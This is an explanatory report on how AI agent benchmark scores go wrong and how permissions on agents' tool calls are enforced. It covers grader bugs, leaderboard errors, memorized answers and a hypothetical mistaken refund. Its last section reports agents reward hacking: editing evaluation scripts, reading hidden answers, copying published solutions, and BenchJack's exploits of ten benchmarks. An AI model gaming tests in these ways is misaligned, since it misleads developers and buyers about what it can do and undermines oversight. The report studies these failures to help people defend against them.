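# Measurement integrity and permission enforcement for AI agents acting on real systems

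## Scores, actions and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a task by taking actions through tools, over many steps. Businesses use agents to repair software, search the web, answer customers and make payments. Before release, developers give an agent test tasks and count its successes. Managers and buyers treat the count as a measure of what the agent can do. After release, the agent works with passwords and keys to live systems. *Measurement integrity* means that a reported result correctly reflects both what the agent did and the ability or behaviour that its publishers take it to measure. *Permission enforcement* means checking an agent's proposed actions against what it is allowed to do, at a point where the check can still stop them. People who build benchmarks have done most of the work on measurement, while permission is an old subject in computer security.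 The two subjects overlapped in 2026, when agents under evaluation acted on real systems.

### From text to action

A language model by itself produces only text. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. A *tool call* is the model's structured request for one action, such as running a command, making a payment or sending a request to another program's interface (API). It contains the tool's name and a value for each argument. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the cycle. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application then runs code using the values in the call and sends the output to the model, which answers or makes another call.

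The model requests actions on the database or the bank account but does not carry them out. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, it returns a structured call that the developer's application executes, though Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Ordinary code could check each request and refuse it before the action happens, but that code may not exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses this point between request and action as its unit of analysis. It includes reads as well as writes, because fetching a private record also requires authorization.

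The *trajectory* is the record of everything an agent did and saw in one run, and the *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. A grader can examine the trajectory, the outcome (the state of the environment when the run ends), or both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows why the difference matters with the example of a flight-booking agent that can end its run by saying it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide also notes that testing "an agent" means testing the model and harness together, so changing the harness can change the score.

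The harness authorizes a tool call by attaching a *credential* to the request. A credential is a key, token or password that a service accepts as proof of authority. Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, documentation from the payments company, warns that any person, agent or system with an account's ordinary secret key can do anything in that account, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts. Stripe also offers restricted keys with a narrower *scope*, the set of actions and resources that a credential covers. The account's owner sets each type of resource to read, write or none. With either kind of key, Stripe's servers cannot determine why the holder is making the call. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, explains that someone who manipulates a prompt could once obtain only incorrect text, but with tools can now obtain incorrect actions. Broad or long-lived permissions make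 the consequences worse.

### A $40 refund

An online shop might use an AI support agent that can issue refunds. A customer paid $400 for an order, one item arrived scratched, and the shop has agreed to refund $40. The harness holds a company key that can refund any order. The agent reads the ticket, finds the payment and calls the refund tool with $400 instead of $40. This mistake is plausible because the interface described in Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* takes amounts in whole cents, so the agent only has to enter 40000 instead of 4000. Stripe rejects refunds that total more than the original charge, which would have caught the error on a $60 order but not on this $400 one.

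Suppose this happens in a test with a fake shop. The grader checks that the ticket is resolved and that a refund went through. Both are true, so the run passes. Anthropic's sample test for a support agent includes both checks and also requires a refund call of at most $100. That limit would fail the $400 refund but still pass one of $90. Once somebody notices the gap, it is easy to fix. The developers write a grader that compares the amount paid with the amount agreed, run it on the stored trajectories, and correct the table.

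In the live shop, the same call sends $400 to the customer's card, $360 more than the shop owed. The better grader marks that trajectory as a failure, but this doesn't return the extra $360 to the shop.

The model's tool call for a refund can be identical, character for character, in a test run and a live run. Stripe's *API keys* describes one set of keys for live use and another for a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep actions from reaching anything outside it. With a sandbox secret key, which begins with `sk_test_`, the refund is a simulated object and the card networks process nothing, while with a live secret key, which begins with `sk_live_`, the refund moves money.

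### A wrong record and a wrong refund

A measurement error is a false entry in a record. A *real effect* is a change in a system, account or record that someone outside the test depends on. The two harm different people. The wrong pass misleads the shop's developers and anyone they show the figure to, while the wrong refund immediately costs the shop $360. If the refund had instead been too low, at $4, it would have left the customer, who has no say in how the shop tests its software, $36 short.

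Developers can recompute a score if they kept the trajectory and the final state. If they did not, or if the task itself was broken, they can repair the test and run it again. Repeating a refund, however, can pay the customer twice. *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, from the website-building company Wix, explains that its server rejects a duplicate request for a full refund, because the total would exceed the charge, but processes both requests when a partial refund is sent twice. A retry after a network error can therefore turn the shop's correct $40 refund into $80. Stripe lets shops cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only from its dashboard, so an agent that works through the API cannot undo its own refund. After that, the shop has to ask the customer to return the money.

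Wrong scores and wrong actions both have further effects. People copy a wrong score into comparisons and rankings. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, were wrong because its checks let incorrect repairs pass. A mistaken refund affects other systems. Stripe may email the customer, the shop's balance changes, and the agent uses the result of its call to plan its next step.

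Wrong scores and wrong actions can both go unnoticed for some time. A wrong score can stay in a table until someone inspects the grader. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeds 38% of the time, more often than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts an empty response as a correct refusal. A wrong refund does appear in the customer's bank account, after roughly five to ten business days by Stripe's estimate. But customers have much more reason to report a refund that is $36 short than one that is $360 too large, so a shop that waits for complaints will hear mostly about refunds that were too small.

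Whether the score is right and whether the effect does harm are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Harmless effect | Harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Right score** | In the fake shop the agent refunds $400 and the grader fails the run. | Someone has given the test a live key by mistake. The grader correctly fails the run, and the shop has lost $360. |
| **Wrong score** | In the fake shop the agent refunds $400 and the grader passes the run. | In the live shop the agent refunds $400, an automatic quality check marks the ticket as well handled, and nobody looks further. |

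Wrong scores can also count against the agent. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The score is doubtful, though the agent's actions did no harm because no real airline was involved. A real airline might not have agreed that the solution was better.

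A wrong score in a fake shop does no harm until somebody acts on it. Anthropic observes that teams with good tests can move to a new model in days, while others face weeks of checking. That speed is a large part of why teams want scores, but a false score can lead to a decision just as quickly. Suppose the grader that ignores amounts reports 100% for an agent that gets one amount in fifty wrong, and the shop's manager issues the live key because of that score. At 1,000 refunds a month and $360 per error, the shop loses $7,200 a month. A correct score would have helped, but it would not have been enough to decide whether to issue the key, because an agent that is right 98% of the time still has about a 36% chance of getting 50 refunds in a row right (0.98 to the power 50), if its errors are independent.

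### Instruction, permission, enforcement and monitoring

The shop can deal with a $400 refund in several ways, which people often confuse. An instruction is text that the agent reads, such as a line in its prompt to refund only the agreed amount. A permission is what the agent's credential allows, which in this shop is any refund on any order. Enforcement is a check on a proposed action before it runs, at an *enforcement point* where the check can stop it. Monitoring is what people or programs observe during the run or afterwards. In the example, the instruction was correct, but the credential allowed the wrong refund as well as the right one, and no code compared the amounts. Someone reading the refund list the next morning might find the loss.

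Instructions restrict an agent only by influencing its model. A prompt that forbids refunds above $100 may make such refunds rarer, but the agent's key still allows them.

Much of the vocabulary of permissions comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *Authentication* is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. *Authorization* is granting access, or, for an agent's tool call, deciding whether the caller may take that particular action. Stripe easily authenticates the $400 call because it arrives with the shop's own key. Authorization is harder because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, different parties may ask, choose the action, hold the credential and receive the request. In the shop, these are the customer, the model, the harness and Stripe, respectively.

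*Least privilege* is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job needs. The shop's key breaks this rule because the job needed only one refund on one order. Noyan (2026) writes in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that many companies give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering everything its role might ever need. A scoped credential reduces the exposure, but a Stripe key restricted to refunds would still have allowed the $400 refund, because Stripe's permission levels (read, write and none) don't limit amounts.

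A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from both its user and its own permissions, and had no way to specify which it meant to use for which file. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a present-day version in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, answers. The agent's key permits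 the $400 refund whatever the cause, but the refund is an example of a confused deputy if the customer asked for the full sum and the agent complied, and an ordinary mistake if the agent merely added a zero.

Permissions have to be enforced on each call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent a refund tool from authorizing a refund of a particular amount to a particular customer. The paper audits the public code of two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. Checking data types is not enough, because 40000 is a valid number of cents even when a refund of that size is not allowed. Developers can add their own check, and the audit did not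 cover any checks that Stripe's servers may make. Stripe now recommends tagging an agent's key as an agent key, which by default sends refunds and other sensitive actions to a human reviewer.

The same rule can be used for enforcement or monitoring, depending on where the shop puts it. Noyan distinguishes an enforcing deployment, which blocks actions, from an observe-only one, which logs them for later examination. A rule that compares the refund with the agreed amount saves the shop $360 if it is enforced, but only helps explain the loss afterwards if it is observe-only.

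A log or a grader can also miss a violation if it covers only part of the run. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents inside companies, describes two agents handling a payment without the necessary authorization. One checks what it is allowed to see before it opens any protected record. The other fetches the payment policy and the recipient's confidential record at the same time, before it knows whether it is allowed to. Both reach the same final decision, so a grader that checks only the decision gives them the same score, even though the second agent had already read a confidential record without permission.

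## How an agent's score is produced, and how it goes wrong unnoticed

The fake shop's grader passed a $400 refund because its developers had not written a check on the amount. A published score usually depends on more code than the grader. Someone writes a *task* and an answer key. An *environment*, such as a simulated airline with a database of bookings, gives the agent something to act on. The run, or *episode*, has to end in a way that starts the grader. The grader returns a pass or a fail, and the harness logs the agent's actions and their cost. A script then averages the results across episodes, and a public leaderboard lists the average beside those of other agents.

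All of these stages can fail without an error message. If the grader never runs, the harness may store a zero, which looks the same as a failed task. If a script counts a cost twice, the total still looks plausible. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found four such errors by recomputing parts of two public leaderboards from their published files, without running any agents. The leaderboards were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which was set up to make agent testing more rigorous, and the one for τ²-bench.

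### Tasks, environments and two kinds of validity

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, separates two conditions for a sound score. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that a run passes if and only if the agent solved the task. A bug-fixing task lacks task validity if its description omits half the requirements, because a good programmer would fail it. If the description is complete but the tests overlook an important case, the task lacks outcome validity, because a wrong fix passes.

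In 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Only Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, fully met both validity conditions, according to the scores on the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

Errors in benchmarks have made some scores too high and others too low. KernelBench, which tests whether AI can write fast programs for graphics processors, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the input's shape or memory layout, and it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer, used live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and made one agent's score on them 28 points too low. SWE-Lancer,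 a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work.

The flaw that let a do-nothing agent pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks is hard to classify. The paper presents it as a failure of task validity, since the agent passed without knowing any ticketing rules. The website, however, gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. The website's classification seems better, because asking an agent to refuse an impossible request is a fair task, and the fault is in a check that looks for an unchanged database.

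Benchmark developers have since repaired some of these faults. Zhu and colleagues corrected CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. Its grader had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the database never executed the command, which inflated results by 32.5 points. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, announced a new version in *𝜏³-Bench*, with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon. HAL now offers *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks. The other 24 had faults such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, answers that broke the airline's own policy, and requests about dates already in the past.

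Neither Sierra's announcement nor HAL's list of faults covers an agent that does nothing. The τ-bench rule that HAL used for its original airline leaderboard still passes an unchanged database on any task whose reference solution changes nothing. Careful annotation has not prevented errors elsewhere either. BIRD, a benchmark for database queries, is one of the ten in the audit. Its creators had two annotators work independently and then sent the results to experts, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found widespread errors in a subset of the benchmark.

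Environments also change after release. In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of command-line work, released a version with 28 changed tasks. Agents had failed some of the original tasks because outside software had changed, the computing resources didn't match the task, or the description was wrong. After the changes, no task in the set remained unsolved. The earlier unsolved tasks were therefore partly a result of faults in the test, not just the limits of what agents could do.

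### SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests, which check that the bug is fixed and that nothing else broke. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this subset soon became standard in announcements of new models.

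By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reported serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

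In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but only one is in the description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

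The 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If agents could pass those 82 only by knowing the answers in advance, the highest possible score without that knowledge would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI picked the 138 because they were hard, so the audit is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks.

Some models knew answers in advance. SWE-bench's projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning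 showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

Faulty tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, but the two errors do not simply cancel. Some tests pass only code that uses the same arbitrary names as the original fix, and a model that remembers the fix also remembers those names. On those tasks, scores reflect exposure to the answers more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to stop too. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed", and Epoch runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its machines.

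OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. A separate audit of the whole set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

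By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests so weak that an incomplete fix was enough to pass. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what an overly strict test required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

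### When the grader never runs

In τ-bench, the grader runs only when an episode formally ends, either because the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or because the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. HAL ran the same models in both Tool-Calling, a harness written for τ-bench, and the Generalist, HAL's own harness for many kinds of task.

The Generalist runs its own loop until it treats the work as done, then sends the customer one closing message and exits. If it transferred the customer along the way, the grader has already run. Otherwise, the grader runs only if the simulated customer replies with the stop marker, which it usually doesn't. In those cases the grader never compares the database with the expected result, and HAL stored a reward of zero. Liu found that the grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51%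 of the Generalist's.

Liu then graded the missing episodes by replaying the agents' recorded actions through the benchmark's code. The comparison used nine models and the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, so a published gap of 13 points became a tie. Before the correction, a reader could reasonably have concluded that general-purpose agents perform much worse on specialized work.

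Most of the 13-point rise, however, comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads data. On these tasks, τ-bench passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged, so the correction applies the same lenient rule to the Generalist that had helped the do-nothing agent. This is fair for comparing the two harnesses, since Tool-Calling had already benefited from the rule, but it makes 0.43 a poor estimate of ability. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The evidence for this rise is much stronger, because each of the 23 newly passing episodes contains the required change among the agent's own tool calls, which means HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

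The results for single models are weaker. The Generalist trailed Tool-Calling for eight of the nine models before the correction and for seven after it. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance. On episodes that the grader had already scored, the replay reproduced the recorded result 97% of the time for Tool-Calling but 84% for the Generalist. Nearly all of the Generalist's mismatches were recorded passes that the replay marked as failures, so the corrected figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

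As a remedy, Liu proposes that leaderboards publish the share of episodes that reached the grader. Readers who saw "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known that 49% of the episodes were never graded.

### The arithmetic of a fallible grader

A grader that does run can still be wrong. Developers often use a language model as the grader when code cannot easily check the result, and such a grader makes two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *a* the share of failed runs that the grader wrongly passes, and *b* the share of successful runs that it wrongly fails. Then

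observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the agent truly succeeds half the time, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2. Out of 100 runs, the grader passes 40 of the 50 successes and 5 of the 50 failures, so the observed success rate is 0.45.

The size and direction of the error depend on the agent's true rate, *p*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when *p* is below a/(a + b) and too low when *p* is above it. With the numbers here, that threshold is one third. An agent with a true rate of 0.2 would score 0.24, and one with a true rate of 0.8 would score 0.66. The grader therefore shrinks a real gap of 60 points to 42, even though its error rates are the same for both agents.

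Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this gives (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.5, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to grade a sample of runs that the model has also graded, and the correction treats the human verdicts as the truth. For a grader with *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 and an observed rate of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, narrow the confidence interval to just under ten points.

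The correction becomes unreliable when 1 − *a* − *b* is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate of *p* by ten points. A grader that passes everything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the formula divides zero by zero, and the true rate can't be recovered from the grader's results.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The model grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, which the grader had to file under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no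 suitable category. The gate did not use these notes or the grader's scores. Its developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, stopped responding or broke a hard-coded check, so a better grading model would not have changed the result.

Correcting two agents' scores with the same pair of error rates is also unsafe if the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, and the grader wrongly passes 10% of each agent's failures but wrongly fails 20% of one agent's successes and 30% of the other's. The observed rates are 0.45 and 0.40. Correcting both with *b* = 0.2 gives 0.50 and 0.43, an apparent difference of seven points between equally good agents. Similarly, storing ungraded episodes as failures gave the Generalist harness a far higher *b* than Tool-Calling, even though the same code graded both.

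Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions that had known answers, and a third model graded them. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with the same *a* and *b* for both models put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader was almost useless on Gemma's answers, where 1 − a − b was about 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

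Fiedler therefore recommends estimating 1 − a − b separately for each model and publishing it with its uncertainty. This can reveal a problem but cannot certify that a comparison is sound. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the grader's quality did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still made Gemma appear clearly behind. A method that used human labels for each model's own answers did better on both subjects, although it overstated Gemma's lead on biology. It needs a new set of labels for every model, which gives up much of the saving that makes model graders attractive.

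### Logs that mix up the agent and the grader

Someone who doubts a score can read the agent's trajectories. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for τ-bench's airline tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They read trajectories by hand, and also gave two language models the transcript, policy and answer key of each failed run and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. This analysis requires a record of who did what.

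Many of HAL's public airline records list the grader's actions as the agent's. The τ-bench environment adds every action it executes to a list. To work out what the database should look like at the end, the grader resets the data and replays the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the correct actions to the same list. HAL then saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record shows the complete correct sequence. A developer who trained a new model on those records would be training it on the reference solutions.

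The extra actions are hard to remove because their position varies. They usually come at the end of the record, but in some Generalist episodes they are in the middle, because the harness added its closing message after the grader had run. Liu's first audit, published in September 2026, assumed that they always came last and missed 73 such episodes, and Liu corrected the figures in November. The proposed fix is for the environment to label each action with its source (agent, simulated user or grader) when recording it.

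### Costs that count twice

HAL lists what each run cost so that readers can weigh accuracy against price. Its logging software records some model calls twice, once for a wrapper and once for the request inside it, with the same usage figures in both entries. The script that calculated total usage included every entry, so it counted those calls twice. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46.

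Only runs that reached the model through certain software routes had their costs doubled, so the same column mixes true and doubled costs, which can change the order of the agents. *TAU-bench Airline*, HAL's results page, lists a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, when the actual cost was $74.99. Other runs on the page cost between $0.31 and $180, so this one doesn't look odd. Liu recommends counting only the outermost entry for each call and publishing the ratio of the total for all entries to the total for outermost entries, which would make an exact doubling easy to notice.

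### Old runs under new graders

Benchmark maintainers correct their graders, but the old scores stay on the leaderboard. τ²-bench has a command that regrades stored trajectories with the new code, which is supposed to keep old and new results comparable. Liu ran the command with four versions of the grader.

A re-grade can change a ranking even when nothing malfunctions. The maintainers had announced that one release would alter scores on the banking tasks, and published the results before and after. The new grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another release substantially changed the passing criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that scores would stop being comparable. Re-grading 800 old episodes changed some verdicts from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, 77 in total, and swapped the order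 of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The telecom tasks produced the largest error. They can run in a solo mode, in which the agent makes the tool calls that a simulated customer would otherwise make. The re-grading command detects this mode by checking for one specific agent name. Four stored files came from a closely related agent with a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message. The command printed warnings about individual calls but still reported scores, which were 59 to 82 points lower than before. One fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A comparable file with the expected agent name kept its old score, which suggests that the name check caused the drop.

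Liu wants each score to be labeled with the version of the grader and task data used to produce it, and each re-grade to include a list of changed verdicts. The command should also stop with an error when too many replayed calls return different results from the original run. τ²-bench has adopted part of this. Since version 2.0.0, its leaderboard has shown results from the two generations on separate tabs.

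### What the maintainers changed

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and the leaderboard already carried new notices. According to the notice on costs, the overstatement varies from row to row. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. It also tells anyone using the trajectories to remove the reference actions first.

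The numbers have not changed. As of 3 November, HAL had not recalculated the costs, and its archived files still contained the grader's actions. Nobody at τ-bench or τ²-bench had answered the reports about their code, and an outside contributor's fix for the name check was still waiting for approval.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects more of them because the likely causes are common: harnesses that end conversations in their own way, logging software with several layers, and graders that change while old results stay up. Each piece of code behind the four errors was sensible by itself, and a reviewer would probably have approved it. HAL's errors were found because its team had published the trajectories and an outsider replayed them. People who downloaded those files before October have no notice of the errors, so Liu also proposes putting a machine-readable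 list of known faults inside the dataset so that every copy includes it.

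## When the agent itself corrupts the measurement

The software around the agents on HAL's leaderboard caused the ungraded episodes and the doubled costs. But an agent that can edit files and run commands can also make its own score wrong. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Researchers often call it cheating, although most of them judge a run by what the agent did, regardless of what it may have intended.

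An agent can change the grader, which is known as *evaluator tampering*. If the fake shop kept its grading script in a folder that the support agent could edit, the agent could rewrite the script so that every refund passed. An agent can also read hidden answers, such as by finding the answer key on the test machine or the original programmer's fix online. Or it can exploit a loose success rule without touching the grader or the answers. For example, if a speed test uses the same inputs for its warm-up and its timed run, a program can score well by storing the results during the warm-up. File permissions can stop tampering, and keeping the answers out of reach can stop copying, but a loose rule has to be rewritten.

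### Locking the grader

In machine-learning work, the grader is often a script in the same folder as the code the agent has to improve. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens when the agent can edit that script. The agents had to improve a small model that predicts credit risk, classifies photographs or judges the sentiment of a sentence. In each run, the agent proposed changes to the files, and the test software applied them, trained the model and evaluated it. The software also logged which files the training code read and compared the reported score with one from a reference script.

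The experiment had four *trust regimes*, which differed in where the score came from and whether the training code could read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks under each regime, then ran ordinary agents whose prompt asked only for a better score.

| Regime | Script that produces the score | Can training code read the test data? | Scripted attacks that worked | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
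|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | The agent's editable copy | Yes | Tampering and reading test data | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | A clean copy outside the workspace | Yes | Reading test data | 0% |
| Test data denied | The agent's editable copy | No | Tampering | 50% |
| Fully locked | A clean copy outside the workspace | No | Neither | 0% |

With the evaluator locked, the agent could still edit its own copy of the script, but the edit no longer affected the score. Ordinary agents' runs took 25 to 31% longer at the median with a locked evaluator. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, full locking added only about 2% to the run time.

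The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. Both models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old, and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, however clumsy. The rate is also exactly 50%, pooled over two agent designs with no breakdown, so it could come from one design that always edited the script and another that never did. The logs show no ordinary agent reading the test data, but they may not record reads by separate programs that the training code starts.

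The result on locking is more robust because it depends on where the score is computed and very little on how a particular model behaves. In the mutable regime, a high score could come from a better model or from an edited script, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone. Valid measurement therefore depends on file permissions inside the test, and least privilege applies there as it does in the live shop. An agent may need to see its score, but it does not need write access to the program that computes it. SWE-Lancer had the same fault because agents could overwrite its archive of tests.

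### Attacking ten benchmarks

Established benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write an exploit. The exploit must get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, run through the benchmark's official entry point, and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

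BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of ten popular benchmarks and near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. It reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The most damaging were designs in which the agent and the grader shared an environment or the grader relied on output the agent could write.

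Some flaws also put the computer running the test at risk. One part of AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, ran with administrator rights and had access to the software that controls containers on that computer. Its tasks were database questions, which required neither permission. An agent that exploited the grader could then have taken control of the computer.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had better isolation or stricter handling of the agent's output. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of the four were hackable, and none were on OSWorld or the web-browsing test WebArena. Benchmarks that ran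 the agent and grader together needed a redesign.

A zero here means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a better attacker might find one. The same coding tool, Claude Code, served as both attacker and defender. The audit shows that high scores are possible without doing the work, but not how many published scores came about that way.

Wang and colleagues turned the flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, many of them about permissions. Designers should run the grading code outside the agent's container, make test files read-only, withhold administrator rights from the agent and limit its internet access to the sites a task needs. They should also run an agent that returns empty responses and investigate any task it passes. That check would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's airline tasks before release.

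### Finding shortcuts in recorded runs

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 agent trajectories from 15 benchmarks to learn how often agents use such openings. They call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to succeed. Their method, HackDetect, uses a language model to look for evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. All three are required, so a run does not count if the agent opens a hidden answer file but submits its own work.

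An agent can complete this chain without breaking any rule. Frontier Science is meant to test scientific reasoning, but many agents found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. HackDetect flagged 331 of the 494 passing runs, or 67%, a rate that excludes the 466 failed runs. On AutoLab, a set of research tasks, it flagged 24 of 36. Rates elsewhere ranged from zero to 21.7%. For five benchmarks, Shao and colleagues had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates do not describe the benchmarks as a whole.

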